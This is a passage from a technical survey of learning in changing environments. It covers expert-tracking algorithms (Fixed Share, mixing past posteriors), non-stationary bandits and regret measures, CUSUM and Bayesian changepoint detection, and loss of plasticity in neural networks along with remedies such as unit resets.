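De Silva and colleagues also tested two language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, on the first three coin scenarios. Each prompt described the kind of process and gave 1 to 100 outcomes, and the model had to predict the 20 most likely to come next. Giving the models more outcomes did not reduce their error, even for the i.i.d. coin. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the test is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

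Work from 2026 has turned to in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) studies lists of examples whose labelling function changes along the list, either smoothly or at random. In the smooth case, the function depends on an example's position divided by the length of the list, so it changes less from one example to the next when the list is longer. This case is therefore close to the assumption of a bounded rate of change.

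In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) study sudden changes at unknown times. They prove that some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can detect such a change from the examples in their input and adapt to it. They also gave pretrained forecasting models information about change points, without retraining them. This improved forecasts of infectious diseases and of market volatility around announcements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The committee publishes its meeting dates in advance, so a forecaster can know when a change may come without inferring it from past prices.

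## Deciding whether to keep what was learned before the change

A learner can decide whether to keep its predictor for rule A without knowing whether the rule will return. It needs to weigh the memory needed to store the predictor against the expected amount of retraining if it discards the predictor.

### The price of a stored rule

Suppose that an agent would make 50 errors relearning rule A from scratch, and that it would avoid 5 errors by using the old predictor's memory for something else. Suppose also that if A returns, it does so while the agent is still in service. Deleting the predictor then adds an expected 50 errors times the probability of a return, while storing it adds 5 whether or not A returns. Storing is therefore better if that probability is above 10%.

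The learners who had seen 99 days without A would choose differently. The one that assumed a fixed return hazard of 1% a day puts the chance of a return at 27%, so the expected loss from deletion is 13.5 errors and it should keep the predictor. The one that considered all hazards equally likely puts the chance at 1%, so its expected loss is 0.5 errors and it should delete the predictor. The one that expected very long waits puts the chance at 9%. Its expected loss from deletion is 4.5 errors, slightly less than the loss from storage, so it should also delete the predictor.

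The decision depends on the agent's assumed service life. If the agent with the fixed hazard retires in 30 days, the chance that A returns before then is only 7%, and deleting the predictor causes 3.5 errors on average. This agent should store the predictor only if it has at least 47 days left.

Storing the predictor for A may also add errors, say 0.05 a day. The learner should then keep the predictor only while having it ready is expected to save more errors than that. On day 200, A has a 27% chance of ever returning and, if it does return, a 1% chance of doing so the next day, so having the predictor ready saves 0.135 errors a day on average. This saving falls as B lasts longer, because the change is more likely to be permanent. On about day 320 it drops below 0.05, and the learner should delete the predictor, even though A still has a 10% chance of returning some day.

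Kumar and colleagues build the same reasoning into their definition of continual learning, in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward within a limit on computation. They point out that "forgetting non-recurring information is not 'catastrophic'", because such information takes up capacity and never adds to reward. But this objective values a stored rule only if the rule keeps coming back, since 50 errors made once do not change an average over an infinite future. An agent with a limited service life should count even one recurrence.

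### Fixed Share

The calculation above depends on a probability of return, which depends on a prior. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, offers guarantees that need neither. An expert is any source of predictions, such as a person, a formula or a trained model. At each step the learner combines the predictions of n experts into its own, then observes the outcome and each expert's loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of a benchmark. For a changing world, the benchmark is the best sequence of experts that switches at most k times, chosen in hindsight.

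The guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. This is compatible with the result that no predictor succeeds on every sequence, because a regret bound only limits how much worse the learner can do than its experts. If all the experts predict badly, the learner may too.

The bounds are simplest for log loss, which is −ln p when the prediction gave probability p to the outcome that occurred. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses. If the best of n experts never changes, the learner can start with equal weights and update them by Bayes' rule. Its combined prediction then gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/n of the probability that the best expert gave it, so its regret is at most ln n, or about 13.8 for a million experts.

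This method fails after a change. Suppose the experts include a predictor for rule A and one for rule B, each giving 95% probability to its rule's label. After 500 examples under rule B, the A predictor's weight is so small that it would need roughly 500 examples under rule A to recover. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solved this with an algorithm called Fixed Share.

1. Give each expert a weight of 1/n.
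2. Predict with the weighted average of the experts' predictions.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−loss) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. For log loss, this is Bayes' rule.
4. Take a small fraction α of every weight and divide the total equally among all n experts. Then return to step 2.

Step 4 keeps every weight at or above α/n, so an expert that starts to predict well can regain weight. However, the algorithm has no long-term memory. An expert that was right for months and then failed ends up with the same weight as one that was never right.

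### Mixing past posteriors

Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could do better if the best expert keeps switching within a small pool of m experts out of n. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) answered this in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* by changing only step 4. Their algorithm divides the fraction α in proportion to an average of all past posteriors, instead of equally. A posterior is the list of weights after the Bayesian update in step 3, so experts that once had large weights receive most of α.

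The effect is large when there are many candidates. Suppose the predictors for A and B are two of a million, and α is 0.002. Under Fixed Share, the weight of the A predictor falls to about 2 in a billion while B holds. If A has held for half of the time so far, mixing past posteriors keeps that weight at about 1 in 1,000. When A returns, the ratio of its predictor's weight to the B predictor's grows by a factor of about 14 per example on average, so the A predictor catches up after about eight examples under Fixed Share and about three with mixing.

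The simplest version gives every past posterior equal influence and stores only the current weights and a running average. Bousquet and Warmuth proved a better bound for a version that gives a posterior from d steps ago influence proportional to 1/d. That version has to store every past posterior unless it uses an approximation. In Bousquet and Warmuth's experiments, the two versions performed about equally well.

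Those experiments used artificial data and 20,000 experts. In one, the best expert changed every 200 steps, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Fixed Share lost about the same amount at every change, while Bousquet and Warmuth's mixing algorithm recovered faster whenever an earlier expert returned. In another, ten experts took turns being best, and the cycle ran three times. Fixed Share did slightly better in the first cycle, when every expert was new, and the mixing algorithm did clearly better after that. When the best expert changed only once, the two algorithms performed identically.

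Mixing also helped with regimes too short to learn in one visit. When two experts alternated as the best, the first for 200 steps at a time and the second for 50, Fixed Share did worse than a method that never switched, because each short regime ended before Fixed Share had caught up. The mixing algorithm raised the second expert's weight a little on each visit, and after five visits it could adapt in time.

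### A million candidates and 20 switches

Mixing past posteriors worked, but for a decade nobody could say which prior beliefs it corresponded to. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012) found an interpretation in *Putting Bayes to sleep* by pairing each model with a schedule of when it is active. They call each pair a specialist. An inactive specialist copies the combined prediction of the active ones, so its weight stays the same however long it is inactive. Ordinary Bayesian updating over all such specialists gives the same predictions as mixing past posteriors. The interpretation also explained why the bounds count each switch twice. The schedules are independent, so one specialist has to stop and another has to start at the same moment. Koolen and colleagues then chose a simpler prior over schedules and obtained a better bound.

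Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, showed that using this simpler prior amounts to keeping two lists of weights, the current posterior and a slow-moving average. The average takes in a fraction θ of the posterior at each step and determines how the algorithm redistributes the fraction α. Their regret bound also avoids double-counting the first time each expert becomes the best.

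The table gives the bounds for log loss with 10,000 examples (T) and a million candidate models (n), two of which (m) alternate over 20 switches (k). The bounds are simplified slightly by writing T for T − 1.

| Method | Bound on regret | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share | (k+1) ln n + k ln(T/k) + k | 434 |
| Mixing past posteriors, equal influence | m ln n + k ln(T/k) + k + k ln T | 356 |
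| Mixing past posteriors, decaying influence | m ln n + 2k ln(T/k) + k ln(m−1) + k + k ln ln(eT) | 343 |
| Koolen and colleagues | m ln n + 2k ln(T/k) + (k−m+1) ln(m−1) + 2k | 316 |
| Robinson and Herbster | m ln n + k ln(T/k) + (k−m+1) ln(T(m−1)/(k−m+1)) + 2k − m + 1 | 310 |
| Bayes' rule over all allowed sequences | logarithm of the number of sequences | 169 |

For comparison, if the two models are the predictors for A and B, the total loss would be about 1,985 for a learner that always used the model for the rule in force, and 6,931 for one that gave each label a probability of one half.

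The method in the last row treats every allowed sequence of experts as a separate hypothesis with equal prior probability, so its regret is at most the logarithm of the number of sequences. There are about 10⁷³ of them here, and Koolen and colleagues note that reproducing this calculation efficiently is NP-hard in general. The practical methods approximate it with one or two weights per model.

Fixed Share's bound includes ln n, or 13.8, for identifying the right model after every switch. The bounds for the methods with memory include this term only once for each of the two models, but they add at least about 6 at each return for locating the switch. Memory therefore lowers the bound only when there are many candidates. With ten candidates instead of a million, the bound falls to 193 for Fixed Share but only to 287 for Robinson and Herbster's method.

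Preparing for a return that never comes also makes the bound worse. With one permanent switch among a million candidates, the bound is 38 for Fixed Share and 49 for the decaying version of mixing. In this case, the best θ in Robinson and Herbster's method is zero, which turns the method into Fixed Share.

The values in the table assume that the learner sets α and θ using the true numbers of switches and returns, which it does not know in advance. Koolen and colleagues give a version that needs no such settings, but its bound in this example is 576. A learner that only needs to choose between Fixed Share and a method with memory can treat the two algorithms as experts and combine them by Bayes' rule. Its loss is then at most ln 2, or about 0.7, above that of whichever does better, so it does not have to decide whether old regimes return.

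These algorithms keep all million models and run each of them at every step, so they never have to decide what to delete, but they must store every model. A neural network that stores everything in one set of weights has no intact earlier models to return to, and methods for giving it some have their own drawbacks.

### Returns in larger sets of choices

*Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build memory out of standard components. One algorithm learns which actions are good overall. For each action, a second algorithm with only two options learns when to consider that action, so switching involves a two-way choice however many actions there are. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) replaces the fixed sharing rule with a policy that controls the sharing, and one version uses a transformer for this.

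Memory is harder to use when the choices form a continuous space, such as all settings of a model with d parameters. An algorithm can cover the space with a fine grid and treat each grid point as an expert, but the number of points grows exponentially with d. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) asked whether a fast algorithm could match the grid method's regret. For exp-concave losses, a common class, the grid method has regret of about md + k, while known fast algorithms relearn after every switch and have regret of about dk.

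No fast algorithm can get regret much below k√d, where k is the number of switches and d is the number of parameters, even if the best choice alternates between only two points. This result assumes a conjecture about how hard it is to detect a hidden pattern in a random hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two nodes. With 10,000 parameters and 1,000 switches, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the grid method's regret is 21,000, the limit for fast algorithms is 100,000, and the known fast algorithms reach 10 million. Knowing that the past will return is therefore less useful when finding the old solution again takes too much computation.

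For more strongly curved losses, fast algorithms already achieve regret of about k, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Relearning then adds so little regret that remembering old solutions barely helps. This matches the calculation for rule A, where easier relearning would also have favoured deletion.

### When the agent sees only what it tries

In the expert setting, the learner observes how every expert would have done, so it can notice that an old expert is right again without having to test it. A bandit agent may miss an arm's recovery unless it keeps testing the arm.

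An agent should test a failed option less often as it grows more confident that the change is permanent. Suppose arm 1 yields 0.5 per step, and arm 2 has dropped to zero but would yield 1 if it recovered. Each test of arm 2 before it recovers loses 0.5, as does each step of delay in noticing the recovery. If arm 2 has a 1% chance of recovering at each step, testing it about every 14 steps minimizes the expected total loss, at about 7. An agent that gives up on arm 2 loses 0.5 on every step after the recovery. If the chance of recovery is only 0.1% per step, the best interval is about 45 steps.

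Researchers usually judge agents in changing bandits by dynamic regret, which is the sum over T steps of the agent's shortfalls from the expected reward of the best arm at each step. Guarantees on dynamic regret depend on how the world may change, and Min and Russo review the usual rates.

- If the identity of the best arm changes S times, dynamic regret can be kept to about √(ST), ignoring constants, the number of arms and logarithms. In a regime of T/S steps, an agent needs to lose only about √(T/S) while finding the best arm, and S regimes together give √(ST). For 20 switches in 10,000 steps, this is about 450.
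- If the reward distributions drift by a total of V, the rate is V^(1/3)T^(2/3). An agent that restarts every r steps loses about T/√r in total to relearning and about rV to outdated estimates, and these balance when r is (T/V)^(2/3). For V = 20 and 10,000 steps, the result is about 1,260.

When the choices are points in a continuous space and the learner sees the whole loss function, the corresponding rate is √(T(1 + P)), where P is the total distance the benchmark moves. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) achieves this rate even when the learner's own movements add to its loss.

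All three rates increase as much when the environment returns to an old situation as when it moves equally far to a new one. In an ordinary bandit, memory can improve on these rates only slightly, because the factor that accounts for trying K arms multiplies the whole bound, including the part that memory does not reduce. Zheng and colleagues obtained a clear improvement for problems where few arms have a non-zero loss at any one step and the best arm always comes from a small pool.

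### How predictable the best action is

Min and Russo replaced counts of changes with a measure of how unpredictable the changes are. They consider the sequence of best actions and its entropy rate, which is the average amount of new information needed per step to say which action is best, given the earlier ones. They prove that an agent's long-run regret per step is at most

√(information ratio × entropy rate).

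The information ratio measures how much regret the agent accepts for the information it gains. It is the square of the agent's regret at a step, divided by the amount the agent learns at that step about the best action. For Thompson sampling with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 1.

If the best of two arms switches at random with a 1% chance per step, the entropy rate is 0.056 and the bound is 0.24 per step. If it switches in an exact cycle of known length, the entropy rate is zero, because an agent that has worked out its position in the cycle needs no further information. The entropy rate is also zero for a single permanent change. By this measure, change is difficult for the agent when it keeps happening without a schedule. However, the theory assumes that the agent knows from the start the probabilities that govern how the world changes, including whether old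 regimes tend to return.

Changes that affect all arms equally do not matter to this decision, because the best arm stays the same. In an example modelled on online A/B tests, Min and Russo simulated two arms whose rewards rose and fell together quickly, while the difference between them changed slowly. The better arm switched only five times in 1,000 steps. The agents' regret depended on how fast the difference changed and hardly on the shared swings.

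The bound becomes useless if the best action changes too fast to follow. In that case, Min and Russo compare the agent with a less demanding sequence of actions that is easier to predict. The choice of benchmark matters even in a very simple bandit.

### A benchmark that nobody can reach

In the earlier bandit, arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and a fair coin toss before each step sets arm 2's success probability to 0 or 1. Dynamic regret compares the agent with someone who knows the result of each toss. That person plays arm 2 when it is certain to succeed, which is half the time, and arm 1 otherwise, earning 0.9 per step on average. An agent that cannot see the tosses earns at most 0.8 on average. Over 10,000 steps, even the best possible agent therefore has an expected dynamic regret of 1,000, which makes it appear to perform badly.

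Liu and colleagues use this arm to argue that dynamic regret can be misleading, and they find the opposite fault in weak regret, another common measure, which compares the agent with the single arm that has the best long-run average, given the initial reward distributions. Suppose arm 2's success probability changes only very rarely. Its long-run average is 0.5, so the benchmark is arm 1, which averages 0.8. But an agent that plays arm 2 while it succeeds and arm 1 otherwise earns nearly 0.9 per step, a regret of about −0.1. An agent with zero weak regret might therefore look excellent even though it earns about 0.1 less per step than it could.

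Min and Russo's less ambitious benchmark avoids the first problem, because "always play arm 1" is perfectly predictable and earns 0.8. It avoids the problem only if someone has already worked out that the tosses are not worth following.

The same question arises when an agent decides what to explore, because versions of Thompson sampling built for changing bandits waste steps on arm 2. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives a similar example in which arm 1 succeeds 99% of the time. It shows that Thompson sampling earns at most 0.75 per step, whereas always choosing arm 1 would earn 0.99.

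Their alternative, predictive sampling, spends less on information that will soon be stale. At each step it does the following.

1. Draw a plausible sequence of all future rewards from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Work out the expected reward of each arm now, as if that future were known.
3. Play the arm with the highest expected reward.

If an arm changes slowly, its future rewards are informative about its present ones. The estimate in step 2 then varies from draw to draw, so the arm sometimes has the highest estimate even when another arm looks better on average. If an arm is redrawn at every step, its future rewards contain no information about the present, so its estimate stays at its average and the agent does not explore it. In the bandit with the fair coin toss, predictive sampling always plays arm 1.

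Information about a regime that has ended is stale only if the regime will not return. What an agent learned about rule A helps it predict every later day on which A holds, even after 100 days of B. If the change to B is permanent, that knowledge is worthless. An agent using predictive sampling can distinguish these cases only as well as its beliefs about change allow. In simulations with known models of change, predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling in every changing environment tested.

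### Judging an agent by the situations it met

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) objects to benchmarks based on the best possible behaviour. An agent in a large world cannot go back and try a different action in the same situation, so nobody can estimate what the best behaviour would have earned. The paper also rejects average reward, which Kumar and colleagues recommend, unless the agent can always get from any part of the world to any other. Otherwise, the agent may earn a high average only because it happened to end up in a part where rewards are high.

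Their alternative, hindsight rationality, comes from game theory. An evaluator fixes a set of deviations, which are systematic ways the agent could have acted differently, and calculates how much each would have gained in the situations the agent actually met. This gain is the deviation regret. In the bandit with the coin tosses, one deviation might be "play arm 1 whenever you would have played arm 2". Following it does not require knowing the tosses, so the agent's benchmark is 0.8 instead of 0.9.

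Deviation regret is useful in a changing world because it evaluates only the past, so it doesn't require assuming that situations repeat or deciding whether a change was permanent. Elelimy and colleagues report experiments in which current reinforcement learning algorithms failed to keep learning and deviation regret revealed the failure. However, it is more forgiving than dynamic regret because it compares an agent whose early mistakes led it into a poor part of the world only with what it could have done there. The result also depends on the chosen set of deviations. An agent that has abandoned an arm will show no regret for it unless the set includes trying that arm again.

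### When remembering saves steps

In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) used navigation experiments to measure how much the value of memory depends on the rate of change. Each day, an agent started from home on a grid with barriers and had to reach food, seeing only the cells next to it. Overnight, some barriers disappeared and new ones appeared elsewhere. At a change rate of 0.1, for example, about 10% of the barriers moved. The agent estimated its position by counting its steps, and because a step sometimes took it to the wrong cell, the estimate became less accurate as the day went on.

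The simple agents had almost no memory. They mixed random moves with moves toward the food, which they could sense as if by smell. The more complex agents remembered what they had seen in each cell, kept updating the probability that it was still true, and used these memories to plan a route. They replanned when they hit an unexpected barrier, and switched to searching when planning failed.

On small grids with few barriers, the simple agents did well enough. As the distance and the number of barriers grew, memory helped more, and the best agents with memory needed less than a twentieth of the steps. This advantage disappeared if the barriers moved too much overnight or the position estimates were too inaccurate. An agent that relied on planning alone could do very badly.

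These results favour memory partly because of how the experiments were designed. In most of them the food stayed in the same place, so its location, the most valuable thing to remember, never went out of date. Madani and colleagues also counted only steps, not the memory or computation used. In the calculation for rule A, this means counting the errors a stored predictor saves but setting the resources needed to store it to zero.

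## Methods that follow the present: fading memory, change detection and resets

When storing rule A is likely to cause more errors than it prevents, the learner should forget it and follow rule B. The simplest way to do this is to give each observation less weight as it ages.

### Exponential smoothing

Suppose the café's owner forecasts the daily number of customers. Exponential smoothing corrects the forecast by a fixed fraction K of each surprise:

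new forecast = old forecast + K × (observed number − old forecast).

If the owner expected 100 customers, 80 came and K is 0.1, the new forecast is 98. After many days, the latest observation has a weight of K, the one before it K(1 − K), the one before that K(1 − K)², and so on.

In the 1950s the economist Milton Friedman used an average of this kind to estimate a household's permanent income from its past incomes. In 1960 John Muth worked out what kind of process would make this average the best forecast. In the process he described, each observation is the sum of a level and some noise. The noise lasts only a day, but the level also takes a random step every day, and each step is permanent. Each forecast error therefore combines a permanent part and a temporary part, and the forecaster sees only their sum.

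The best fraction depends on one number, q, the variance of the lasting steps divided by the variance of the noise. Measure all variances in units of the noise, and let p be the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before an observation. The surprise then has variance p + 1, of which p comes from the level, so the best fraction is K = p/(p + 1). The observation reduces the uncertainty to p/(p + 1), which equals K, and the next step of the level adds q. Once the uncertainty has settled, p = K + q. Substituting this into the formula for K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and so

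K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2.

| Ratio q | Fraction K | Forecast after expecting 100 and seeing 80 | Share of a lasting drop absorbed in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 98.1 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 94.6 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 87.6 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 81.7 | nearly 100% |

The economists who argued about whether recessions do lasting damage found it hard to establish whether lasting shocks exist at all. Muth's forecaster needs to know only how large they are relative to the passing ones. If the model is right, the forecaster can estimate this from the record, because each day's change in customer numbers has a correlation of −1/(q + 2) with the change of the day before. But small values of q are hard to estimate this way, because the correlation is −0.498 when q is 0.01 and −0.5 when the level never moves.

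In Muth's model, the best forecast for tomorrow is also the best forecast for every later date, because future steps are as likely to go up as down. An owner who smooths the receipts through July will therefore forecast July's numbers for October too. If the owner loses 60 customers a day when the students leave, the forecast errors that follow add up to 60/K, or about 220 customers when K is 0.27. When the students return, the same errors occur with the opposite sign, and both sets recur every year.

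Smoothing also works on the stream of rules A and B, if the learner averages how often recent labels agreed with rule A and predicts by A while the average is above one half. With K at 0.10, the average falls below one half about seven examples after the switch to rule B. With K at 0.62, the latest example outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so the learner reacts to the switch at once. But it also reacts to every flipped label, and it errs 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Muth's formula does not give the best K here because the rule jumps instead of drifting. A learner would do better with a long memory during a regime and a short one just after a jump, but it would have to notice the jump.

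### How fast a detector can be

The standard detector is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes it in a survey of the work of Gary Lorden, the statistician who first proved how well it performs.

Suppose the learner predicts by rule A and notes whether each prediction was wrong. The probability of an error is 5% before the change and 95% after it. The evidence for a change from each outcome is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. An error counts ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and a correct prediction counts −2.94. CUSUM adds up the evidence, sets the total back to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Without the return to zero, the 1,000 examples under rule A would bring the total to about −2,650,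 and it would take another 1,000 examples under rule B to cancel it.

The average evidence per observation after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution P₁ and the old one P₀:

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(x) ln( P₁(x) / P₀(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For the jump from 5% to 95%, it is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65.

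A detector that raises an alarm too easily is useless, so Lorden fixed the average number of observations between false alarms, γ, and asked how short the delay could be. He measured the delay in the worst case, over every possible time of the change and every possible record before it. In 1971 he proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a delay much below

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀),

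and that CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ achieves this. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for every γ, provided that the threshold gives exactly that rate of false alarms.

With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, ln γ is 9.21. The formula gives 3.5 observations for the jump from 5% to 95%. In practice this means four, because three errors in a row bring the total only to 8.8. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the divergence is 0.0207 and the formula gives about 450. At ten examples a day, the learner detects the first change within half a day and the second after about six weeks.

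For weak changes, however, the formula overestimates the delay at this rate of false alarms. For these changes, a threshold of 9.21 produces far fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 observations, and lowering the threshold until the rate is exactly one per 10,000 cuts the average delay to about 200 observations. Even so, a regime that lasts less than three weeks would usually end before the detector raised an alarm.

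*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to the moment when a language model starts making things up. The paper estimates that 33 measurements taken at each token together provide about 3.5 units of evidence. If one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable, the minimum detection delay is therefore about 1.3 tokens. The estimate assumes that the measurements are independent, and they could provide less evidence if they overlap.

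Lorden's formula does not depend on whether P₁ is new, so a return to rule A takes as long to detect as a move to an unknown rule that differs equally from B. CUSUM needs to know P₁ in advance, but Lorden also analysed a version that tries a range of possible new distributions and uses the one that fits best. For a standard family of distributions, its delay approaches the same limit as false alarms become rarer. Remembering old regimes therefore does little to speed up detection and mainly helps after the alarm, when the learner needs something to predict with.

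Detection methods differ in what the learner discards after an alarm. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, used a CUSUM to monitor an agent that learns from rewards. Because such an agent keeps changing its own behaviour, its rewards can change even when the world has not. The method therefore estimates how well one fixed policy would have done in two batches of experience, reweighting each batch to correct for the policy that gathered it. In a simple test in which nothing had changed, a well-chosen fixed policy gave false positives in 5% of comparisons and a badly chosen one in 17%. After an alarm, the agent clears its optimiser's running averages of past gradients but keeps its network's weights, and with them what it had learned.

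### Every regime as a new one

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates a probability for every possible age of the current regime, whereas a CUSUM only gives an alarm or no alarm. This age, called the run length, is the number of observations since the last change point. The designer supplies a prior over the parameters a regime may have and a hazard H, the probability that the current regime ends at the next step. When an observation arrives, the algorithm does the following.

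1. For each run length, work out how probable the observation was, given only the data from that run.
2. Multiply this by the run length's previous probability and by 1 − H. The result goes to a run that is one step longer.
3. Multiply by H instead of 1 − H, and add up the results over all run lengths. The sum goes to a run length of zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and predict the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths.

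The list of run lengths grows with the record, but the algorithm can drop those with negligible probability.

In the stream of rules A and B, let each observation be whether the label agrees with rule A. Suppose H is 1 in 1,000 and the prior treats all rates of agreement between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 examples under rule A, one disagreement raises the probability of a change within the last few examples to only about 2%. Four disagreements in a row raise it to about 97%. The algorithm then bases its prediction almost entirely on those few examples, as it should on day 101.

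On day 201, when the 200-day cycle returns to rule A, the algorithm does the same thing. Based on the new run alone, the probability of another agreement is 5/6 after four agreements and reaches 95% after 18 in a row. The 1,000 examples from the first 100 days do not contribute, because Adams and MacKay assume that each regime's parameters are drawn independently from the prior. With a continuous prior, the probability that two regimes have exactly the same parameters is zero. The basic algorithm therefore treats every change as permanent in the exact sense, however many times a rule returns, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

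Changing the hazard H would not help. Adams and MacKay allow H to depend on the run length, so a designer who knew that regimes last 1,000 examples could make the algorithm predict a change on day 201, but it still would not predict rule A. Models that recognise a returning regime have to store its parameters, so they belong with the methods that keep the past.

Whether the assumption does harm depends on the data. Adams and MacKay tested the algorithm on the dates of British coal-mining explosions between 1851 and 1962. If a new safety law in 1887 lowered the accident rate for good, starting afresh was right. They also used 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, where jumps in the average reflect layers of rock. If the drill passes through the same kind of rock twice, the algorithm has to learn the same average twice.

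### Networks that stop learning

Smoothing and run-length models can always start afresh, but a neural network starts each regime with the weights from the previous one. After many regimes, these weights can be a poor starting point. The network then fails to follow the current regime, even when earlier regimes will never return and following the current one is its only task.

Dohare and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a long series of two-class image tasks, on which networks ended up no better than a linear model. For each task, they drew two classes from a set of 1,000, trained the network on 1,200 images for 250 passes, and tested it on 200 others. They also reset the output weights whenever the task changed. A real stream would not reveal when to do this, so the decline did not come from a failure to detect change.

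Their other experiments varied the kind of change.

- A larger network learned to recognise 5 classes of small photographs, then 10, and so on up to 100, always training on all the classes so far. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.
- A simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.
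- When the friction stayed constant, the same method improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.
- In a series of 800 tasks, networks classified handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a new random order for each task. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. It also fell when each task lasted for a million examples, and in networks with anything from 100 to 10,000 units per layer, though most in the smallest.

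There are about 10¹⁹³⁰ ways to shuffle the pixels, so in practice no digit task ever returned. The first series also scored only the current task. These experiments measure how well a network adapts to the current task, and a method could do perfectly on them while remembering nothing from earlier tasks. The ant on constant friction is the most troubling case because its floor never changed. An agent's changing behaviour alters the data it learns from, and here that alone was enough to impair learning.

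### Disputed causes

Dohare and colleagues found three changes in the digit networks that accompanied the decline. By the end, up to a quarter of the units were dead, outputting zero for every image. A dead unit passes back no gradient, so training cannot change its incoming weights. The networks' weights also grew larger, which can slow learning, and more units became redundant, so a few could produce nearly all of a layer's output.

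Dohare and colleagues conclude that the loss of plasticity must have causes beyond these three signs. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse, yet networks trained with it looked about the same as the others on all three measures.

Later work has proposed several explanations for loss of plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks keep their plasticity. Since these networks can learn only linear relations, the paper suggests that a network needs enough nonlinearity to represent its task but loses plasticity if it has too much. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the curvature of the error as a function of the weights. At the start of a task that the network will fail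 to learn, most of the directions that had meaningful curvature have already lost it, which leaves gradient descent few useful directions in which to change the weights.

*The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that researchers have been studying two contrasting failures under the name "plasticity loss". The paper distinguishes them by how strongly the network pulls similar inputs together or pushes them apart. In the first type, the network pulls them together very strongly. If the paper is right, a search for a single cause was bound to produce conflicting answers.

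These accounts may be compatible, since a network full of dead and redundant units could well have few useful directions left to move in. But a sign that appears before the failure may not be its cause. Stronger evidence comes from changing one suspected cause and checking whether the network keeps learning.

### Resetting parts of a network

The mildest remedy is L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. On the two-class image tasks, it kept networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the shuffled digits, it only slowed the decline, because units continued to die. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights, stopped the decline on the digits almost completely, but only with the right amount of noise.

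Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual and also replaces its least useful units.

1. Score each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, as a running average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step.
2. Set aside units that are too new to judge.
3. At a very low rate, pick the unit with the lowest score and give it fresh random incoming weights.
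4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already does.

In the experiment with 100 classes of photographs, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. On the ant with constant friction, the agent kept improving throughout, although the method also needed a little L2 regularisation to be reliable.

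Other resets differ in what they replace and when. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) proposes resetting single weights instead of whole units, so a unit can lose one useless connection and keep the rest. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) proposes resetting a unit when evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. In the paper's experiments, this method consistently did better than competing methods and was less sensitive to its settings.

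Researchers disagree about whether resets are necessary. Dohare and colleagues hold that lasting plasticity requires a random component besides gradient descent, and *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* argues that resets are necessary by analysing a single unit whose targets an adversary chooses. Yet L2 regularisation, which has no random component, was enough for 5,000 image tasks, and deep linear networks seem to need no remedy. Resets may therefore be necessary only for some networks and some kinds of change.

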